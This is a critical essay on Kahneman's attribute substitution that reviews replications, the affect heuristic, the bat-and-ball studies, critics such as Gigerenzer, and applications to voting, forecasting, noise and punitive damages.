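The failed replications weaken two of the chapter's examples, but they don't show that people consider their whole lives when asked how happy they are. An order experiment tests whether an earlier question changes what a person uses to answer the next one. In Many Labs 2, satisfaction with relationships and with life correlated at about .4 in either order. That could mean that relationships matter to happiness, or that many people judge their lives by their relationship alone, whichever question comes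 first. In the second case, substitution would be common even though the order of the questions had no effect. The results do count against the claim that a passing prompt or mood easily dominates the answer.

The Tom W. and Linda studies don't depend on the findings about dating or the weather. But the general claim in the 2011 chapter extends well beyond those studies to everyday opinions about politics, money and one's own life. The happiness experiments were among the few pieces of direct evidence for that wider range.

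In *A Meta-Scientific Perspective on "Thinking: Fast and Slow"*, a post from December 2020, Schimmack also assesses the whole book and estimates that between 12% and 46% of its significant results would replicate. He grades individual chapters with his R-Index, which uses the strength of published results to estimate how often they should succeed, then subtracts the amount by which the actual success rate exceeds that estimate. If every study in a chapter worked but their average estimated power was 80%, the index would be 60. Seven chapters, not including the ninth, score below 50, which he counts as failing. The fourth, on priming, scores lowest at 19.

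That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the index is calculated from the published statistics. The difference Strack and colleagues reported in the dating experiment is strong enough to imply a power of over 99%. The method is good at spotting collections of barely significant results, but it can't detect a strong result that later studies fail to replicate.

### The affect heuristic

The chapter closes with the affect heuristic, an idea Kahneman takes from the psychologist Paul Slovic. People judge the risks and benefits of something by how much they like or dislike it. Someone who dislikes nuclear power, for instance, will tend to think it both dangerous and of little use, although these are separate matters. In reality, riskier things are probably more useful, if anything, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

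Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, including Slovic, tested this in two ways in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In the first study, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars, pesticides and surfing. About half had only 5.2 seconds to answer each question. If feelings are quicker than analysis, hurried people should rely on them more, and their ratings of risk and benefit should be more negatively correlated. The correlation across students, averaged over the items, was −.37 under time pressure and −.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −.71 and .07.

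The result depends on the method of calculation. When Finucane and colleagues instead calculated a correlation for each student across items, leaving out two extreme ones, the averages were −.45 and −.33, a difference of borderline significance. Time pressure also sped the students up less than the design suggests. Those with a clock took about 4.4 seconds per rating and those without one took about 5.5, so neither group deliberated for long.

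The second study was a better test of cause and effect. Students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and then rated them again. Each student read about either high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. Logically, a text about safety gives no information about usefulness, but after students read that nuclear power has a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a 10-point scale, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

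Individual responses fit the prediction less consistently than the averages did. The text changed the rating it was supposed to change in only half the cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time, and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. Fewer than a quarter of all cases therefore showed the full predicted pattern.

Unlike the happiness experiments, this study has held up in a large replication. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated it with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain.

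| Text about | Average change in the rating the text did not address |
|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk fell by 0.14 (predicted to rise) |

The exception is the text about low benefits, which had also failed for two of the three technologies in 2000. Efendic and colleagues suggest that such texts may not arouse much feeling, or that people may sense that useless technologies are rarely allowed to be dangerous.

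Efendic and colleagues also acknowledge that neither they nor Finucane and colleagues measured whether the texts changed how much people liked each technology and whether that change altered the second rating. People might instead reason that a heavily regulated industry with a good safety record must be worth having, or take "risky" to mean little more than "bad". The replication makes it fairly certain that judgments of risk and benefit influence each other, but it is less certain that people answer "How do I feel about it?" in place of both questions. Efendic and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with time pressure.

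### Do people notice?

Substitution is supposed to happen without the person noticing, and most of the experiments above do not test this. Psychologists have examined it most closely with Frederick's bat-and-ball puzzle, where the tempting wrong answer is ten cents. In the book, Kahneman puts the error rate above 50% at Harvard, MIT and Princeton, and above 80% at some less selective universities. The error can be described as a substitution in which people read "the bat costs $1 more than the ball" as "the bat costs $1".

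Frederick found some evidence that people are unaware of the mistake. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005), he reports that those who got the puzzle wrong guessed that 92% of people would solve it, while those who got it right guessed 62%.

Wim De Neys, Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé (2013), in *Bats, Balls, and Substitution Sensitivity*, gave 248 French students the standard bat-and-ball puzzle and a control version in which one item simply costs a stated amount, so there is nothing to substitute. Only 21% solved the standard version, while 98% solved the control. Students who got the standard puzzle wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control, though still fairly sure of it. If they had answered the easier question without any inkling of the difference, they should have been equally confident in both answers.

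People can lose confidence in an answer without knowing what is wrong with it. The phrase "more than" makes the standard version harder to read, and that alone might make people less sure. Bence Bago, Matthieu Raoelison and De Neys (2019) therefore asked for another answer in *Second-Guess*. People who had said ten cents rarely found the right one, but they tended to guess lower, which suggests they had some sense that ten cents was too high.

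Noticing may also help less than Kahneman supposed. In *The Formation and Revision of Intuitions* (2023), Andrew Meyer and Frederick report 59 studies, most of them about this puzzle, with a total of 72,310 participants. They tried various ways of getting people to think again, but participants often kept the wrong answer. Many did so even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

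## How readers took up the idea, and what critics said, 2012 to 2026

Readers began applying substitution to their own fields within months of the book's publication. In January 2012 the economist Bryan Caplan, then blogging at Econlib, described a "eureka moment" on reading the chapter. He wanted to know how students in introductory economics could be so certain of views he thought absurd. A student who can't say what level of tax progressivity is most efficient can easily say how much they admire or envy the rich, and may mistake that for an answer to the question about efficiency. Caplan rebuilt Kahneman's table with five economic questions of this kind.

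Caplan had no data, though he suggested that economists could run experiments to find out which substitutions their students make. Readers noticed the problem within hours. One asked whether there was any fallacy the idea couldn't explain, since people can always replace "Is X true?" with "How do I feel about X being true?" Another disputed Caplan's suspicion that people who are asked which policies would make Americans richer think instead of policies that hurt people they dislike. The reader thought they were more likely to ask which policies would make them personally richer. Both substitutions are plausible, and nothing in Caplan's table shows which one people make. A third reader suggested that Caplan, a libertarian, decides whether government can correct people's irrationality by asking himself how much he dislikes the word "government".

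### "The brain uses heuristics"

On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well, Kaj Sotala also worked from the 2011 book and called its idea the "Substitution Principle". He extended it to biases missing from Kahneman's table. For example, he proposed that people in couples overestimate their own share of the housework because they compare the chores they remember doing with those they remember their partner doing. He also turned the principle into a habit with three steps: noticing that a question is hard and that an answer came at once, working out which easier question it might answer, and looking for a better way to answer the original.

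A commenter objected that any answer that isn't completely random will correlate with something, so one can always claim that the person was really answering a question about that thing. To the commenter, the principle only restated that the brain uses heuristics. Sotala conceded that one can't predict from the principle which heuristic a person will use, but replied that one can still predict that an instant answer to a difficult question is probably an answer to a simplified one. The commenter said, rightly, it seems, that anyone who knew about heuristics would already expect that.

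Another commenter gave a more promising reply, which was that if a person substitutes a question, their answer should be a good answer to the substitute. Plenty of shortcuts don't work this way. Someone who always ticks the middle box on a questionnaire is using a heuristic, but they aren't answering an easier question about the subject. On this reading, substitution is a narrower claim than "the brain uses heuristics", and it can be shown to be false. If people are answering the easier question, their answers should change when the answer to that question changes, but not when only the answer to the target question changes. Kahneman and Tversky ran a test along these lines when they compared two groups' rankings, whereas Caplan and Sotala only listed plausible pairs of questions.

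In *Prereq*, another LessWrong post, Hazard (2019) returned to Kahneman and Frederick's 2002 paper and asked how anyone could distinguish a brain that swaps questions from one that applies a heuristic, since both could give the same answer. Hazard concluded from the paper's "as if" wording that Kahneman probably didn't mean a literal swap, but Hazard still kept the idea as a prompt for self-examination. For example, a person convinced that their future holds nothing good might ask whether they have instead answered a question about their life right now. Hazard also suggested looking for questions one is good at answering, since those are the most likely to be substituted.

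The objection mostly doesn't apply when readers use the idea as a prompt to reconsider, because a false alarm wastes only a minute. But none of these writers tested whether using it improves people's judgment, and the bat-and-ball experiments give little reason to expect that second thoughts will help.

The philosopher Nick Byrd, also drawing on the book, noticed that he was substituting an easier question in his own research. He would set out to ask how reflective reasoning can be rational and end up explaining how it works. A reader pointed out that the hard question is sometimes badly formed, and that Alan Turing had openly replaced one at the start of his paper on machine intelligence. Byrd agreed that replacing a question is fine if the researcher says so and argues for the change. This makes Turing's substitution closer to the deliberate kind Pólya recommended than to the errors Kahneman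 described.

### Anger, joggers and free will

Kahneman tried applying substitution to the findings of Joshua Knobe, a Yale philosopher who runs psychological experiments on philosophical questions. In their published dialogue, *A Characteristic Difference* (Knobe and Kahneman 2016), Knobe describes asking people about a universe in which earlier events completely determine everything anyone does. Asked whether anybody there could ever be morally responsible, most people said no. Asked about one particular person in that universe who does one bad thing, they tended to say that he was responsible, which contradicts the first answer.

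Kahneman suggested that in the second case people answer based on how angry they feel. They wouldn't be angry at someone who wasn't responsible, so they infer responsibility from their anger. Knobe replied that patients with frontotemporal dementia, who have a reduced capacity for emotion, hold the person responsible just as often. Kahneman then suggested instead that people look for someone responsible when an event is unusual. Knobe answered that people also say a person in the determined universe goes jogging of his own free will.

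Kahneman offered a second substitute, "Does that person feel free?", a question that arises naturally about an individual but not about a whole universe. He added that this explanation could also be false. Knobe thought it was, and cited studies in which Dylan Murray and Eddy Nahmias asked whether what people do in such a universe depends in any way on what they want, think or decide. People tended to say no in the abstract and yes about an individual, so the same split appeared with a question that was not about freedom. Knobe allowed that "attribute substitution of some kind" might be responsible, but not this particular substitution.

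Anger can't be the general explanation, because nobody is angry at a jogger, and the results from the dementia patients suggest that it isn't needed even for wrongdoing. The proposal about feeling free is stronger than Knobe's reply implies. Murray and Nahmias changed the question, so their result can't show how people answer the original one. But it does make a single explanation for both splits more attractive, and people are unlikely to substitute "Does he feel free?" for a question about causes.

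The exchange neither refuted nor revised Kahneman's general idea. He fell back on the claim that concrete cases evoke "neighboring questions", but he didn't name a new one, and no experiment could count against that claim. To show that people can substitute without confusing the concepts, he cited the dating study, though later replications have undercut its broader lesson. The exchange went much as the LessWrong critic would have predicted, but Kahneman was thinking aloud in a friendly conversation, so it would be harsh to hold him to each suggestion.

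In the Tom W. study, the base rates give some independent idea of what a good answer looks like. Kahneman calls the questions about free will "impossible", and if they have no correct answer, it is hard to say which of the two replies is the substitute, a problem neither man raised. Murray and Nahmias's question does have a correct answer, because in a determined universe people's wants are part of the chain of causes and so still affect what they do. The people who answered in the abstract got this wrong. If anyone switched questions, it may have been them, perhaps by taking "determined" to mean "bound to happen whatever you want", whereas Kahneman expected substitution in the concrete case.

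### Gigerenzer's heuristics

Gerd Gigerenzer had been making a more systematic version of the LessWrong complaint since 1991. In his 1996 reply to Kahneman and Tversky, he wrote that their dispute was about research strategies more than particular results. He denied claiming that mistakes simply vanish when researchers ask "how many?" instead of "how probable?", and called for detailed models of the mental process that explain when and why they vanish. In *Personal Reflections on Theory and Psychology* (2010), published a year before *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he complained that parts of psychology had replaced theories with surrogates such as one-word explanations and lists of dichotomies. Both complaints can easily be made against "substitution" and the two systems.

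One of Caplan's readers recommended Gigerenzer's work and gave the example of a baseball player catching a fly ball. The player fixes his eyes on the ball and adjusts his running speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant. This brings him to the right place without his having to calculate where the ball will land, which he could do in principle. The example fits Kahneman's definition of substitution well enough, since the player answers an easy question about an angle in place of a hard one about a trajectory. But Gigerenzer's description also specifies what the player observes and does from moment to moment, and implies that he may be unable to say in advance where the ball will land, none of which can be inferred from the word "substitution".

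Gigerenzer also argues that simple rules can be *more* accurate than fuller calculations, not merely cheaper. The statistical reason is that a method can go wrong in two ways. It can miss in the same direction on average (bias), or its answers can jump about depending on which data it happened to learn from (variance):

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a formula that weighs ten factors has no bias, but its weights come from a small sample and give it a variance of 9. A rule that looks at one factor might have a bias of 2 and a variance of 1. Its total error, the bias squared plus the variance, would be 5, compared with 9 for the formula. The rule would be more accurate even though it ignores relevant information. With enough data, the formula's variance would shrink and it would become more accurate than the rule. So whether answering an easier question is a mistake depends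 partly on how well anyone could answer the hard one.

Kahneman said little in reply. Jason Collins, in *Kahneman's optimistic view of the mind*, searched *Thinking, Fast and Slow* for Gigerenzer's name and found it once in the index and five times in the notes, only one of them substantive. In that note, Kahneman argues that the mind can process a great deal of information at once, so it needn't limit the information it uses to judge quickly. Collins points out that this reverses the usual roles, with Kahneman defending the powers of the human mind. Kahneman's argument is a reasonable objection to the view that people rely on one or two cues, but it doesn't address the complaint about labels. Research World's *Kahneman bingo and Gigerenzer golf* notes that the two camps' experiments give similar results and that they disagree about how to interpret them. Their views on accuracy, at least,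 are similar, since Kahneman also writes in his chapter that answering the easier question sometimes works fairly well.

### Voters and the last year

A study of American voters comes closer to what these critics wanted. In *Substituting the End for the Whole*, Healy and Lenz (2014) try to explain why presidential election results follow the election-year economy much more closely than growth over the president's whole term. They use the 2002 name for the idea, attribute substitution.

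Presidents can rank differently on election-year growth than on growth over their whole term. In an invented example, annual growth is 4, 3, 2 and 0% under one president and 0, 1, 2 and 4% under another. The economy grows more in total under the first president, by 9.3% against 7.1%, but the first faces the voters in a year without growth.

Healy and Lenz first asked voters how they meant to judge. Lenz (2014) reports in *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth* that, to the researchers' surprise, people said they gave roughly equal weight to all four years, with a little extra for recent ones. In the experiments, participants looked at graphs of the economy in each year of an unnamed president's term and then rated the economy over that term. They gave the final year extra weight, although they could also see the earlier years. When the researchers supplied total growth over the term,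 the extra weight disappeared. Lenz bases these conclusions on more than two dozen studies.

Lenz also looked for the pattern outside the laboratory. In a 2012 poll described in YouGov's *Why recent economy matters*, respondents rated the economy since 2008 on a four-point scale, and then separately for 2009, 2010, 2011 and "these days". With the other periods held constant, a one-point better rating of "these days" went with a 0.44-point better rating of the whole period, compared with 0.15 points for 2011. Lenz admits that some respondents may have taken "these days" to cover much of Barack Obama's term, and that ratings of the whole period could have influenced ratings of "these days", though the result held after controls for party and approval of Obama.

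The experiments are better evidence than the poll, and in some ways better than the chapter's own examples. Healy and Lenz established the target question by asking people, named one substitute, and removed the effect by making the target question easy to answer. If voters simply cared most about recent growth, telling them the total for all four years shouldn't have changed their ratings so much. But voters may just use whichever number is handiest, in which case they used the total only because someone had printed it for them. The evidence that they wanted to judge by the total is what they said, and people like to say that they weigh all four years equally.

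Hellwig and Marinova (2016), in *When evaluating a president's economic performance, voters look across their entire record*, question whether real voters are so shortsighted. In a March 2012 survey, they asked 539 people how the economy had changed over the past year and another 505 how it had changed since Obama took office. Unemployment had fallen over the year but was still higher than at the start of his term, so anyone who substituted the recent trend would have got the longer question wrong. On unemployment, 60% got the longer question right and 47% the shorter one. Some of the 60% may have been right only because they were gloomy about jobs, and on economic growth the short-term group did better, by 41% to 28%. Hellwig and Marinova found that both short-term and long-term assessments informed people's voting intentions. This single survey about one election, taken eight months early,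 doesn't overturn the graph experiments, but it makes it less certain how much they explain about elections.

### Forecasters

In *Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner warned forecasters about substitution. Principus' *Superforecasting* (2022), a set of notes on the book, reports that they call it "bait and switch" and consider all of Kahneman's heuristics to be essentially this maneuver. They seem to draw on both versions of the theory, since the page-by-page notes in Biopolitics and Bionews (2016) list both "attribute substitution" and System 1.

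One of Tetlock and Gardner's cases is the 2002 American intelligence report that said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It is hard to settle whether that judgment was *reasonable* on the evidence of the time, but easy to see that it was *incorrect*. People tend to answer the easier question and believe they have answered the harder one. Caplan reprinted the passage in *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch*, on his blog Bet On It. Tetlock and Gardner agree with the political scientist Robert Jervis that the conclusion was both reasonable and wrong. But they fault the analysts for stating it as a certainty when they should have given it a probability of perhaps 60 or 70%. A less certain report might have changed votes in Congress.

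In a 2015 master class for the online magazine Edge, Tetlock warned forecasters against replacing "Is this an accurate forecast?" with the question of whether the story is interesting. Added detail makes a story more engaging but less probable, as with Linda. He also said that ordinary forecasters have trouble distinguishing the chance that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would fall within six months from the chance that he would within twelve. The twelve months include the first six, so the second probability can't be lower and should usually be a good deal higher. If people give the same answer when the question changes in this way, they were probably answering a different question. This check is useful because it doesn't require guessing what that question was.

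### Noise

By the late 2010s Kahneman had shifted his attention from bias to noise, the unwanted variation between judgments that ought to agree, such as different sentences for the same crime. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen, "I really don't think of bias that much." Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes another part of the interview, where he says that nearly all the research and much of the public discussion is about bias. He meant that they neglect noise.

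*Noise*, which he wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, came out in 2021. Substitution is still in it. LSE's *Book Review* (2022) mentions the familiar pair about life satisfaction and present mood, whose experimental support had weakened by then. What changed was the kind of error Kahneman was looking for. If everyone substitutes the same question and converts the answer in the same way, their errors point in one direction and averaging won't remove them. If people substitute different questions, or convert the same feeling differently, the result is noise. Kahneman told Cowen that taking 12 underwriters' assessments of one risk would eliminate the noise and leave the bias. (Strictly, averaging 12 independent judgments cuts their spread to about 29% of what it was.)

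The work on punitive damages, which Kahneman had used to support the chapter's pair of questions about dishonest financial advisers, shows both kinds of error. Sunstein (2024) looked back on this work in *The outrage heuristic*, after Kahneman's death. People rated personal injury cases for outrage and for deserved punishment on scales from zero to six. The two ratings were highly correlated, and the ratings of one group of six people predicted another group's well, whatever their age, income or race. But the groups' dollar awards varied widely. Groups that rated a defendant's conduct at four might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million.

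Sunstein explains that a dollar scale has no top, and nobody had given the jurors a reference point for what a given sum should mean. This qualifies the 2011 book's account of intensity matching, because people can agree closely on how strong a feeling is and still disagree widely when they express it in money. In a study of about 3,000 people, six-person juries generally awarded more after deliberating than their median member had favored beforehand, and in 27% of cases they awarded at least as much as their highest member had favored. One jury whose members started between $200,000 and $10 million settled on $15 million.

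Sunstein also reports an experiment on what people leave out when they go by outrage. According to the economic theory of deterrence, penalties should be larger when wrongdoers are more likely to escape. If only half of victims sue, damages must be twice the harm for a company to bear the full cost of that harm on average. Kahneman, Sunstein and their colleagues varied the probability of detection between groups, but this didn't affect the awards, even when they drew attention to the probability. In a second experiment, a strong majority rejected adjusting penalties for the probability of detection.

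An economist would say these people were answering "How outraged am I?" in place of "What penalty would deter this?" But nobody had established that they meant to answer the question about deterrence, whereas Healy and Lenz tried to establish which question their voters meant to answer. Someone who believes that punishment should fit the wrong, whatever the odds of being caught, has a reason to consult their outrage and ignore the odds. Sunstein has a better argument that doesn't depend on the economic theory. People judge how outrageous a case is by comparing it with others of the same kind, so their penalties for different kinds of wrongdoing can form a pattern that they would reject if they saw it laid out.
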